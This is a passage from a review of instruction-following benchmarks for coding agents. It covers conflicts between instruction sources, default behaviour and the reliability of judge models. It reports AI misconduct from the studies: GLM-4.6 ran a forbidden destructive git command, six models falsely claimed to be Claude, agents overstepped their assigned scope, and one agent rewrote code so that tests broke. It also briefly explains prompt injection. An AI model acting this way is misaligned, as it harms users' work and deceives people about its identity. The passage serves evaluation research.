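This comparison is weak because each harness had different tasks. In the public release, 54 tasks use Claude Code, 11 use Kilo and 7 use Droid. The paper's scores imply a similar imbalance in the full benchmark. Each model's overall rate should be the average of its three harness rates, weighted by the number of tasks, and the published figures fit about 178 tasks in Claude Code, 26 in Kilo and 13 in Droid. With 13 tasks, one task can move a model's Droid score by nearly 8 points. The kinds of task also differ, since the results by source include skills only for Claude Code. *PLE* used the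 same tasks in each harness, and some models' scores still changed a lot between harnesses.

### Skills, long runs and feedback

In Claude Code, all eight models had their lowest per-constraint rate on skill files. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 68.2 percent of the skill-file checks, compared with 97.9 percent of the project-file checks. MiniMax-M2.1 passed only 21.7 percent of the skill-file checks, while the older MiniMax-M2 passed 57.9 percent, even though the newer model did better on all six other sources.

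Agents may score low on skill tasks partly because they don't open the skill. Every skill task checks whether the agent used a skill, chose the right one and followed its steps. An agent that does the job without opening the skill will probably fail all three checks. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an agent would ignore a skill's instructions after reading them.

Seven of the eight models had their lowest all-or-nothing rate on system-prompt rules. Claude Opus 4.5 followed every system-prompt rule in 44.0 percent of its Claude Code runs and passed every skill check in 58.5 percent. The rate may be lower for system prompts because they contribute more checks per task.

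Most models, though not Claude Opus 4.5, also had lower all-or-nothing rates in longer runs. Ding and colleagues attribute this drop to "context fatigue". But they grouped runs by the number of turns the agent happened to take. Hard tasks take more turns, and so do runs in which the agent gets stuck. A longer run can also trigger more conditional rules.

Feedback helped all four models the researchers tested with it. They took tasks on which a model had partly failed, added the failed checks to the user's message as explicit constraints, and ran the model again. GLM-4.6's all-or-nothing rate rose the most, from 21.4 to 38.2 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose the least, from 38.4 to 45.6 percent.

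As in MultiCodeIF's repair test, no comparison group retried without feedback, so some of this gain may be luck. The feedback also changed where the rules came from, since a rule from a skill file or system prompt now appeared in the user's message as well. Even so, the best model broke at least one rule in more than half of its runs.

### MiniMax's role and its public leaderboard

Several of OctoBench's authors work at MiniMax, which makes two of the eight models, including the second-place MiniMax-M2.1. The three judges come from other companies and give largely the same ranking, but using outside judges can't correct for any advantage in the choice of tasks. MiniMax's model card, reproduced in DeepInfra's *MiniMax M2.1*, describes the test as an internal benchmark, so the company had it before other developers did. MiniMax could have improved its model on similar tasks without training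 on the test.

The scores on MiniMax's public leaderboard are higher than those in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 has an all-or-nothing rate of 36.2 percent there, MiniMax-M2.1 has 26.1 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 22.8 percent. MiniMax also cites these figures in its model card for MiniMax-M2.1.

The main reason is probably the difference in tasks. The public release has 72 tasks, the same number that annotators wrote by hand for the full benchmark, so it may leave out the model-generated ones. It also has a smaller share of tasks about system prompts, 15 percent instead of 25 percent, and most models had trouble following system prompt rules in full. The public tasks have slightly more checks on average, so shorter checklists can't be the reason. The judging may also differ. The paper averages three runs and three named judges, while the model card describes an average of four runs and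 the dataset card doesn't name a judge. Comparing a new model's leaderboard score with the paper's results would make the new model look better than it is.

### A prescribed order of priority

The rules in the main OctoBench tasks don't contradict each other, because the annotators checked that they were all compatible. Real instructions do conflict. In MiniMax's example, a user asks an agent to skip writing tests this time, but the project's AGENTS.md requires tests for every commit.

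An instruction hierarchy settles such conflicts by ranking the sources. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed one in 2024 that puts system messages first, followed by user messages, conversation history, and tool output, in that order. The ranking lets a company set limits that its customers can't remove. It also protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file for an agent to obey when a tool returns the text.

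*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow this order. Its 3,538 examples span nine tasks, covering formatting rules, ordinary language tasks, guarding a password and using tools. In one task, the system message tells the model to extract the verbs from whatever the user sends, and the user sends a passage and asks for a Spanish translation. The right response is a list of the passage's verbs. A program compares the model's response with the correct list, so a translation lowers the score.

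Each task has three versions. The reference version puts all the instructions in one user message, to measure how well the model does the task itself. The aligned version spreads compatible instructions across several sources, and the conflict version adds an incompatible instruction from a lower-ranked source. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
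| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

The reference scores show that the models could do the tasks, so inability doesn't explain their conflict scores. Llama 3.1 70B had the best reference score but the worst conflict score. GPT-4o probably led because OpenAI trained it on the hierarchy. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and a dataset released in 2026 trains models to follow the same order, so current models may do much better.

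Wording mattered as well as rank. In the verb task, models scored 31.8 on average when both instructions were mildly worded. A stricter system message raised the score to 37.1, but a stricter user message lowered it to 9.3. Zhang and colleagues also tried stating the full order of priority at the start of the system message. This barely helped Llama, whose average rose from 14.0 to 17.1, and it lowered GPT-4o's score on the language tasks from 71.7 to 65.7.

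IHEval can score a response as wrong because it fixes the order of priority in advance. That order suits a public chatbot, whose users can't edit the system message, and Zhang and colleagues say they have this situation in mind. It fits coding agents less well because the user may also have written the project file, and the four ranks have no separate place for project files or skills. IHEval also discourages replies that ask for clarification, although a programmer might prefer a question to a guess.

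### Watching which source wins

For OctoBench-Conflict, Ding and colleagues wrote 32 extra tasks, each with one pair of contradictory rules from two sources, and had a judge model record which source the agent followed. They set no order of priority between the sources, so neither outcome counts as a failure.

| Model | System prompt beats user (%) | System prompt beats project file (%) | User beats project file (%) |
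|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.4 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.9 | 72.2 | 88.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.2 | 66.7 | 82.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.3 | 88.2 | 66.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 47.6 | 61.1 | 90.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 46.7 | 77.8 | 86.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 37.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 36.0 | 83.3 | 95.7 |

Every model followed the system prompt over the project file in most cases where the two conflicted, and did the same with the user's instructions. When the system prompt and the user conflicted, four models favored the system prompt and four favored the user.

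A model's average can hide large differences between rules. When the system prompt banned emojis and the user demanded them, GLM-4.6 always obeyed the ban. But when the system prompt banned "git reset --hard", a command that can permanently delete work, and the user asked for it, GLM-4.6 ran it every time, sometimes after checking the repository's status. Six of the other models always refused. In one emoji conflict, Kimi K2 Thinking compromised by making the code comments livelier with phrases such as "Here be dragons".

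In a pilot experiment for Harness-IF, Huang and colleagues also tested which source an agent follows when rules conflict. The experiment had 916 runs across five sources, nine models and four pairs of incompatible style rules. Programs, rather than a judge model, determined which rule the agent had followed, with a clear result in 889 runs.

The researchers ranked the five sources for each model by the number of conflicts in which the model followed them. System prompts, project files and user messages tied for first, with an average rank of 2.22. Tool descriptions averaged 3.78 and skill descriptions 4.56. The tie suggests that models don't simply favor the latest instruction, because the user's message comes last in the prompt and should then have ranked first alone.

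A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings, gives a similar picture. If λᵢ and λⱼ are the ratings of two sources, then:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(λⱼ − λᵢ))

The ratings are 0.65 for project files, 0.60 for user messages, 0.57 for system prompts, −0.53 for tool descriptions and −1.29 for skill descriptions. A project file should therefore beat a system prompt 52 percent of the time, a tool description 76 percent of the time and a skill description 87 percent of the time. The differences among the top three are within the margin of error.

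Agents give skill descriptions the lowest priority when rules conflict, but otherwise they follow most of the rules in them. In Harness-IF's main test, where the rules don't conflict, agents followed 78.6 percent of the rules in skill descriptions and 73.6 percent of those in system prompts. The priority order in conflicts varies by model, and only six of the nine models put the overall top three sources ahead of tool descriptions and skill descriptions last.

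### Why the tests disagree about project files

In OctoBench-Conflict, the eight models on average followed project files in about 24 percent of conflicts with system prompts and 18 percent of conflicts with user messages. In the Harness-IF pilot, models followed project files about as often as system prompts or user messages.

One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues swapped the rules between sources. In half of the runs, one source had rule A and the other had rule B, and in the other half they reversed this. Suppose rule A asks for a summary at the end, rule B forbids one, and a model writes a summary 80 percent of the time whichever source asks for it. If the system prompt always has rule A, the model will follow it in 80 percent of conflicts, and the system prompt will seem to take priority. With the swap, the model follows the system prompt 80 percent of the time in one half and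 20 percent in the other. The average is 50 percent, which shows that the source made no difference.

Ding and colleagues don't describe such a swap, so their results could depend partly on which rules they put in the project files. The strength of the wording could also affect the results, as it did in IHEval. The content of a request can also suggest its priority. A user who wants to skip the tests "this time" is making an exception to a standing rule, and most people would expect the exception to take precedence.

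The OctoBench-Conflict sample is also small. Its percentages for conflicts between system prompts and project files are consistent with about 18 runs per model, or six tasks run three times each. One task with an unusually forceful system prompt could change a model's result by 17 points. The pilot has more runs but only four pairs of rules, all about style, so it provides no evidence on whether a project file could override a ban on a dangerous command.

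The two tests used different models and may have delivered the project file differently. Ding and colleagues note that harnesses differ in whether they insert the file automatically and whether they shorten it. If an agent has to open the file itself, it receives the rules as tool output, which many developers train their models to trust less. A fair test of these explanations would use the same models and harness, swap each pair of rules, and include conflicts about safety as well as style.

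### Obedience without a settled priority

OctoBench-Conflict also included a question about identity. The system prompt told each model that it was a Claude agent, and the user asked whether it was really Claude or GPT and demanded the truth. All eight models claimed to be Claude, though six of them are not. Those six misled the user by following the system prompt, so following a source is not always right.

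Xu and Wu show how much can depend on which source of rules has priority. They built 40 small Python projects in which the project file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify print() while the code used logging, a more flexible way to record messages. Each kind of conflict also appeared in reverse. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

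The agents followed the file in 90.1 percent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the disagreement in 79 of its 80 runs, so it hadn't overlooked the code. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. According to Xu and Wu, the agents favor the file because the model receives it as an instruction and receives the code as tool output.

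They then added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. With this sentence, they instructed the agents to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent, and neither agent rewrote existing code. The effect is far bigger than Zhang and colleagues got by stating an order of priority. The models are newer, and the added sentence covers one specific kind of conflict instead of ranking every source.

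The same line of code can therefore be right or wrong depending on a sentence elsewhere in the prompt. A checklist based only on the project file would pass an agent that used print() even after the user gave priority to the code, when using print() would disobey the user.

Some researchers and developers write the priority into the prompt. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) attaches a privilege number to each instruction, including four incompatible rules about how much code and tool detail a coding agent may show, so a scorer can work out which rule should apply. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a small research agent whose system prompt tells the model to follow any workspace instructions it receives. A model that follows the project file is therefore also following the system prompt.

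No single order of precedence suits every project. Xu and Wu assume that the file is out of date, but a team that has just decided to replace print() with logging might update the file first and the code later. The agent would see the same kind of disagreement between file and code, but here it should follow the file.

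## Obeying a rule or doing it anyway

An agent that writes print() because the project file asks for it and one that writes it out of habit produce the same line of code, so a checklist passes both. Similarly, if a model usually adds a docstring (a short description at the top of a Python function) unprompted, a benchmark with the rule "write a docstring for every function" gives it credit for something it would have done anyway.

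Default behavior is what a model does on a task when nobody states the constraint. A constraint can agree with the default, as the docstring rule does here, or oppose it, as a ban on docstrings would. It is neutral if models have no clear tendency either way. Agreement can be coincidental. In a Minesweeper task from *ICLWorld* (2026), a test of agents learning rules from their context, one model satisfied the rule on all three boards without being given it. The model opened the first safe cell in reading order, which happened to be the cell the rule required.

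A user who wants docstrings may not care whether the agent writes them out of habit or because of an instruction. But a team with unusual conventions needs to know whether an agent will change its habits, and a score based largely on rules that match those habits is poor evidence that it will.

Some benchmarks partly deal with this problem. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) has 1,012 general instructions that go against what models learn in training, and some models rank lower on it than on IFEval. For SWE-IF, Zhong and colleagues removed rules that one model nearly always followed, which probably excluded many that it would have satisfied without being told. But they don't report how often the code from their runs without the rules satisfied the rules anyway, so if the model followed a rule 80 percent of the time, it might have done so just as often without it. CodeAlignBench comes closer, because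 it applies an instruction only if the model's first solution doesn't already satisfy it.

### Finding out what models do by default

Huang and colleagues designed Harness-IF to distinguish following a rule from doing what the model would have done without it. They wrote a library of 642 rules, starting from the instructions in public software projects. The main test has 60 coding tasks of several turns each, such as fixing a bug in a web service. Each task comes with 25 to 35 rules and can test 10 to 27 of them. The rules can appear in any source of instructions except the harness's defaults. Twelve models attempted every task three times, and these 2,160 runs produced 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts on 256 different rules.

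To observe defaults, the researchers had nine models do the tasks without being given the rule, then checked whether the results satisfied it anyway. They labeled a rule only if the results agreed for at least five of the nine models. For example, if seven models add no changelog entry when no rule requires one, a rule requiring an entry opposes the default.

Labels from this probe remain for 287 rules, of which 170 oppose the default, 106 agree with it and 11 are neutral. Most of the other labels come from earlier curation, and a few have no recorded origin. In the whole library, 282 rules oppose the default, 115 agree with it and 245 are neutral.

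### Scoring only the rules that oppose defaults

The benchmark's ordinary accuracy is a pooled per-constraint rate. Against-prior accuracy is the same rate for only the rules that oppose defaults, "prior" being another word for default behavior. If A is the set of verdicts on those rules, |A| is the number of verdicts in it, and s(i, j) is again 1 for a rule kept and 0 for a rule broken, then:

Against-prior accuracy = Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈A s(i, j) / |A|

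An invented task with five rules shows the difference:

| Rule | Relation to the default | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Write a docstring for every function | Agrees | Kept |
| Run the tests before finishing | Agrees | Kept |
| Start branch names with "fix/" | Neutral | Kept |
| Write comments in French | Opposes | Kept |
| Don't add a separate documentation file | Opposes | Broken |

The agent kept four of the five rules, so its accuracy is 80 percent. It kept one of the two rules that oppose defaults, so its against-prior accuracy is 50 percent.

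In the real test, accuracy ranged from 72.1 to 85.9 percent overall and from 66.1 to 78.6 percent on rules that go against the models' priors. All 12 models did worse on those rules. The table shows the top model and the three pairs of models whose order reverses when only those rules count.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Against-prior accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9 | 78.6 | 7.3 |
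| GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5 | 78.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0 | 71.9 | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8 | 75.2 | 3.6 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6 | 66.1 | 7.4 |
| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 5.9 |

The gaps understate how differently models treat the two groups of rules, because overall accuracy includes the opposing rules, which account for 52 percent of its verdicts. Models kept 72 percent of the opposing rules on average, which implies that they kept about 84 percent of the others, 12 points more.

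Changing the measure has a modest effect on the ranking. Opus stays first, but its lead over Sonnet shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.1. Some neighboring models swap places, which could be chance, since the differences in their accuracy are within the margin of error. The gap between the two measures is better supported. It stayed positive for every model, with a 95 percent interval above zero, when Huang and colleagues compared only verdicts that all 12 models shared.

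### Steps left out and limits overstepped

Output control, which covers what an agent produces for the user and in what form, was the weakest category for 11 of the 12 models. One agent, for example, wrote its final reply in the language of the project's files, although a rule required a different language.

| Kind of rule | Share of verdicts (%) | Kept (%) | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
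| Output control | 21.3 | 70.9 | 27.6 |
| Workflow | 24.6 | 76.0 | 26.3 |
| Code style | 16.9 | 79.2 | 15.7 |
| Conditional logic | 14.6 | 80.9 | 12.4 |
| Tool use | 11.6 | 81.6 | 9.5 |
| Numerical limits | 11.1 | 82.6 | 8.6 |

Huang and colleagues also sorted the failures by what the rule required. If a rule requires an action or sets a minimum, an agent can break it only by doing too little; if it bans an action or sets a maximum, an agent can break it only by doing too much.

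| Demand | Verdicts | Failures | Share of failures (%) | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do something or reach a minimum | 27,306 | 6,507 | 77.1 | 23.8 |
| Avoid something or stay under a maximum | 8,443 | 1,758 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Follow a mild preference | 1,867 | 175 | 2.1 | 9.4 |

More than three-quarters of the failures were omissions, mainly because rules that call for action produced more than three times as many verdicts as bans and maximums did. If the two groups had produced equal numbers of verdicts, omissions would make up only about 53 percent of their failures. The benchmark already limits the count of omissions by recording only one failure when several rules about a required file fail because the agent never created it.

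Bans and required actions can have similar failure rates yet change behavior by different amounts, because an agent may keep a ban only because it would seldom have done the banned thing anyway. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless requests that an agent might overdo, for example by deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was authorized to do, but it overstepped in 17.1 percent of the same scenarios when the researchers removed that statement. The statement helped, but Claude Code stayed within bounds about 83 percent of the time without it.

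In long conversations, models may also stop obeying bans sooner than they stop performing required actions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) calls bans "omission constraints." In the worst case it reports, Mistral Large 3 obeyed bans 73 percent of the time at turn 5 and 20 percent at turn 25, but performed the required actions every time. One possible reason is that a required status line appears in each reply, so the model keeps seeing examples of its own compliance, while obeying a ban leaves no such examples.

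### What the labels can't settle

In Harness-IF, only 44 percent of the against-prior verdicts use labels from the probe, while 47 percent use curated labels and 9 percent use labels of unknown origin. Mistakes in the curated labels probably aren't causing the gap, because the gap was larger when Huang and colleagues used only the probe's labels. It averaged 11.8 points with five-of-nine agreement and 10.2 points with seven-of-nine agreement.

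The labels also describe a group of models, so they may not fit each model's habits. If five of the nine models don't write a changelog entry by default, the other four may write one every time, and a model that does so gets credit on an "opposing" rule for following its own habit. Seven of the 12 tested models were not in the probe. Their average gap was 5.6 points, compared with 6.1 for the other five, so the labels seem to apply fairly well to models outside the probe.

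Models may hardly differ in their defaults for simple coding choices. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents six choices between equally correct options, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text. When the project had no similar code to copy, all four agents shared the same default for each choice and followed it in 359 of 360 runs.

But when all the comparable code in the project used the other option, the agents copied it instead of following their defaults, again in 359 of 360 runs. A rule can therefore agree with a model's default in one project and oppose it in another. Harness-IF observes defaults on its own tasks, which is better than measuring them in an empty project, but it gives each rule a single label across all those tasks.

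Opposing rules may also be harder for reasons unrelated to habit. Every scored rule in a user message opposes the default, and models kept only 54.5 percent of these, far below their average for opposing rules in general. Something about the rules or their placement must have made them harder. The mix of rules matters too. Among verdicts from programs alone, the average gap was 13.1 points, partly because that subset has a different mix. (A judge model was involved in about 87 percent of all verdicts, which adds uncertainty of its own.)

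### Running each task with and without the rule

A stronger test would run the same model on the same task many times, with and without the rule. Let p₁ be how often the model satisfies the rule when the prompt states it, and p₀ how often it does so when the prompt leaves it out. Then:

Effect of the rule = p₁ − p₀

Share of failures prevented = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

The second formula is useful because a model that already satisfies a rule 90 percent of the time can improve by only 10 points. Here are some invented results:

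| Rule | Satisfied without the rule (%) | Satisfied with the rule (%) | Effect (points) | Failures prevented (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a docstring for every function | 90 | 95 | 5 | 50 |
| Don't add a separate documentation file | 40 | 80 | 40 | 67 |
| Start every function with a marker comment | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

An ordinary benchmark would report only the "with the rule" column, where the docstring rule looks best even though it has the smallest effect of the three.

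The closest existing study is by Zhu and colleagues. They asked agents to add a feature to a small web application whose existing code all used one option, and measured how often the new code used the other option and also passed the tests. Without guidance, the agents did this in none of 60 runs. They did it in 59 of 60 runs when given a written rule that stated its priority over the existing code, and in 38 of 60 when given a code example instead of the rule. In four open-source projects, adding a rule to the agent's project file raised the count from 0 to 117 out of 120.

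These results are far better than the 72 percent average for opposing rules in Harness-IF, but the conditions were much easier. The agents had one clear rule about one small choice instead of dozens. The comparison also covered only two models and two kinds of choice.

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) chose a rule that no agent would follow by accident, requiring every new or modified function to begin with the comment "// @tracked". In test runs without the rule, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so p₀ was zero and any compliance must come from the rule. This let McMillan look for other factors that affected compliance. For instance, each additional function an agent wrote in a session was associated with about 5.6 percent lower odds of compliance. However, a test with a harmless comment reveals little about rules that change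 how code works.

Other comparisons remove more than one rule at a time. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran agents with and without whole context files. The agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that difference may come from the projects themselves, since a project whose file mentions uv is probably set up for it.

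A comparison can also show that a rule has no effect. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 ran the checks a project required in 92 percent of runs, whether or not the researchers quoted the rule to it. Outside programming, *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compares two versions of an agent that guides people through reflection exercises. An instruction that appeared in only one version's system prompt made no difference to the agent's behavior.

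Another option is to keep the input the same and change what the instruction asks for. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) does this by asking small language models to do a task normally and then to pursue a different, clearly defined objective. A model that gives the normal answer both times is ignoring the second instruction. For code, a benchmark could require docstrings in one run and ban them in the next, and a model that did the same thing regardless of the instruction would fail one of the two.

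The number of extra runs needed is probably one reason that large benchmarks don't test every rule this way. Withholding the scorable rules one at a time would add 10 to 27 runs for every Harness-IF run. Researchers could use fewer runs by leaving out a random half of the rules in each run and then comparing, for each rule, the runs that had it with those that didn't. However, a shorter list can make the remaining rules easier to follow, as Harada and colleagues' style tests suggest, so the results might not apply to the full list.

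The results would also help maintainers decide what to put in a context file. Gloaguen and colleagues found that these files raised the cost of running an agent by more than 20 percent on average, so a rule that only describes what the agent already does may not be worth including. A maintainer who removes such a rule should test again after switching models, because the new model may behave differently by default.

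## How far the verdicts can be trusted

Each benchmark score combines hundreds or thousands of verdicts on whether a model followed a constraint. Researchers get these verdicts from a program, a judge model, or a combination of the two.

AgentIF uses all three methods. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o choose a method for each constraint and write the script or question for it, and people then reviewed the results. GPT-4o is also the judge model. In hybrid checks, such as the 100-word minimum for an abstract, it extracts the passage and a program then measures it. Harness-IF's hybrid method reverses this order, with a program narrowing down the candidates before a judge model decides the unclear cases.

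A checker that relies on a text pattern can reject valid code. Suppose a rule requires a Python function named evict, and the checker looks for a line that starts with "def evict(". If the model puts the function inside a class, Python requires an indent before "def", so the checker misses the function and reports a violation. A checker that parses the code, as SWE-IF's linter does, would find it.

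A judge model can handle an indent but may misunderstand a requirement when it checks a long trajectory. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example condensed from a real case. A hidden system prompt tells an agent never to reveal secrets such as API keys, and never to mention this rule. When the user asks for a key, the agent refuses and explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The judge must check whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing the system prompt. It wrongly answers yes because the agent kept the key secret, even though the agent revealed the rule.

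A hybrid check can fail at the extraction step even if the program works correctly. Suppose a 130-word abstract has two paragraphs, and the model extracts only the first, which has 70 words. The program counts those 70 words correctly but wrongly reports that the abstract is shorter than the required minimum.

### Three measures of agreement

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people or another judge. Percentage agreement, which measures how often the two give the same verdict, can be high even for a useless judge. If a model keeps 90 of 100 constraints, a judge that always answers "kept" will agree with a careful person 90 percent of the time but miss all 10 violations.

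Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Let pₒ be the observed agreement, and pₑ the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the judge that always answers "kept", both pₒ and pₑ are 90 percent, so kappa is 0.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A constant difference doesn't affect it, so a judge that scores every program 10 points higher than a person does can still have a perfect correlation of 1.

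### What three coding benchmarks report

CodeIF, OctoBench and Harness-IF each use a different test of reliability, so their results don't compare directly.

| Benchmark | Comparison | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIF | GPT-4 and human experts | 150 cases | Correlation of 0.87 |
| CodeIF | Human experts and each other | 150 cases | Correlation of 0.85 |
| OctoBench | Rankings from three judge models | 8 models | No model moves more than one place |
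| Harness-IF | Judge model and human labels | 919 verdicts | 69.0% agreement, kappa of 0.515 |
| Harness-IF | GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 116 verdicts | 62.1% agreement, kappa of 0.163 |

In CodeIF, the judge's ratings correlated with the experts' about as strongly as the experts' ratings correlated with each other, which is as much as Yan and colleagues could expect. The judge could still be consistently too lenient, since a correlation wouldn't reveal that. Its job was also fairly easy, because it read one short program instead of a long trajectory.

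Ding and colleagues compared OctoBench's three judges only with each other, so a mistake that all three share would go unnoticed. The ranking is stable across judges only by the all-or-nothing rate. By per-constraint rate, GLM-4.6 ranks third with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, fifth with GPT-5.1 and eighth with Gemini 3 Pro. Many scores are so close that a small change can move a model several places. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, six of the eight models are within 1.5 points of each other.

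The judges don't seem to favor their own outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro served as judges and were also tested, and each gave itself a lower all-or-nothing rate than the other two judges gave it.

The evidence for Harness-IF is the weakest of the three, and 86.8 percent of its verdicts involve the judge. Huang and colleagues compared verdicts with human labels using an earlier setup, which took five votes per verdict instead of the final three. They didn't keep the individual labels or a record of how they drew the sample, and they call the result qualified evidence.

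For the second comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged 200 cases that GPT-5.2 had already judged, chosen to cover different kinds of rules. The comparison excludes 84 of these because at least one judge decided that the rule never applied, lacked evidence or returned an error. On the other 116, the two judges agreed only slightly less often than the judge and the human labels had. Kappa is much lower mainly because its formula implies more chance agreement, about 55 percent between the two judges compared with 36 percent in the human comparison.

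Changing the judge moved individual models' pass rates by −40 to +33 points. Each model has only about ten verdicts, so four changed verdicts can move its score by 40 points, and these shifts are too noisy to show which models GPT-5.2 favors. More reassuringly, the verdicts from pattern matching alone, without a judge, rank the 12 models much as the full results do (Kendall's tau is 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones).

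### Judges tested against human labels

Peng and colleagues provide the human comparison that OctoBench lacked. They collected 2,458 pairs of a model's output and a requirement, including 843 based on OctoBench's checks. The trajectories averaged 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people independently labeled every pair. They agreed on 90.4 percent of pairs (kappa 0.808), and the researchers resolved the rest by re-examining the evidence.

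The study scores judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often the judge passes constraints the model kept and how often it fails constraints the model broke. A judge that always answers "kept" gets 50 percent. The table shows six of the 18 judges on the OctoBench checks.

| Judge | Overall (%) | Task outcome (%) | Tool use (%) | System and project rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
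| GPT-5.4 | 89.4 | 86.4 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.5 | 84.7 | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 81.8 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 72.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.6 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 | 56.8 | 72.0 | 55.2 |

The human labelers' average accuracy against the final labels was 90.5 percent, about the same as GPT-5.4's. OctoBench's published scores come from older judges that this study didn't test.

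The leading judges also made different mistakes. GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as required or applied rules whose conditions never arose. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On average, these judges' sets of errors overlapped by only 20.6 percent on the coding checks. A panel of different judges can therefore correct some mistakes that repeated votes from one judge would not. Repeated votes helped, but most of the gain came within the first three to five. Asking for four or five verdicts in one request lowered every tested judge's score on the coding checks, often by 10 points or more.

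A judge can give a high percentage of correct verdicts and still be poor at detecting violations. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 653 constraints from general writing instructions. People had labeled 555 of these as kept, 65 as broken and 33 as partly kept, so a judge that always answered "kept" would be right 85.0 percent of the time. Eight of the 11 judge setups did worse than that, including GPT-5.2 at 80.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 82.8 percent, both with reasoning turned on. These eight were still more useful than a judge that always answers "kept", because they caught some of the violations. Judges had the most trouble with partly kept constraints, which they labeled "kept" more often than "partly kept".

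Judges do far worse on disputed cases. For *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,486 verdicts by having four models judge replies to general instructions and discarding every constraint on which all four agreed at first. A case counted as easy if the four agreed after a closer look, and as hard if they still disagreed but two stronger models reached the same answer. The version of GPT-4o that AgentIF uses as its judge had a balanced accuracy of 84.4 percent on the easy cases and 56.0 percent on the hard ones, not much better than guessing. Its accuracy on ordinary constraints should be higher, since the test leaves out the undisputed ones. The reference labels themselves came from language models and matched human labels on only 85 percent of a sample of 160.

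GPT-4o was least accurate on rules about the order of items, at 61.3 percent, and also did poorly on format and quantity. Programs can often check such rules, which supports AgentIF's use of code for constraints with a clear pattern.

The choice of judge can greatly affect a published score. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same Qwen2.5-7B replies to CFBench. When the judges checked each whole list at once without giving reasons, Qwen's score was 55 percent with GPT-5.1 as the judge and 80 percent with GPT-4o. When they checked one constraint at a time and explained each verdict, the scores ranged from 62 to 74 percent. This method costs more, but in a separate test it raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy from 63.4 to 82.2 percent.

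Some benchmarks validate their judges with easier tests than others do. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, had models write two answers for each of 500 constraints, one meant to keep the constraint and one meant to break it. It concluded that models can judge compliance reliably, but a deliberate violation is probably easier to spot than an accidental one in an otherwise careful answer. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini as a judge on 250 ordinary responses and reported agreement of 0.82 between the judge and a human annotator, compared with 0.94 between two humans.

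### Why rankings can survive wrong verdicts

A ranking can be right even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. Let t be the true share of constraints that a model keeps, a the share of kept constraints that the judge passes, and b the share of broken constraints that it passes by mistake. Over many verdicts, the model's expected score is:

Measured rate = a × t + b × (1 − t)

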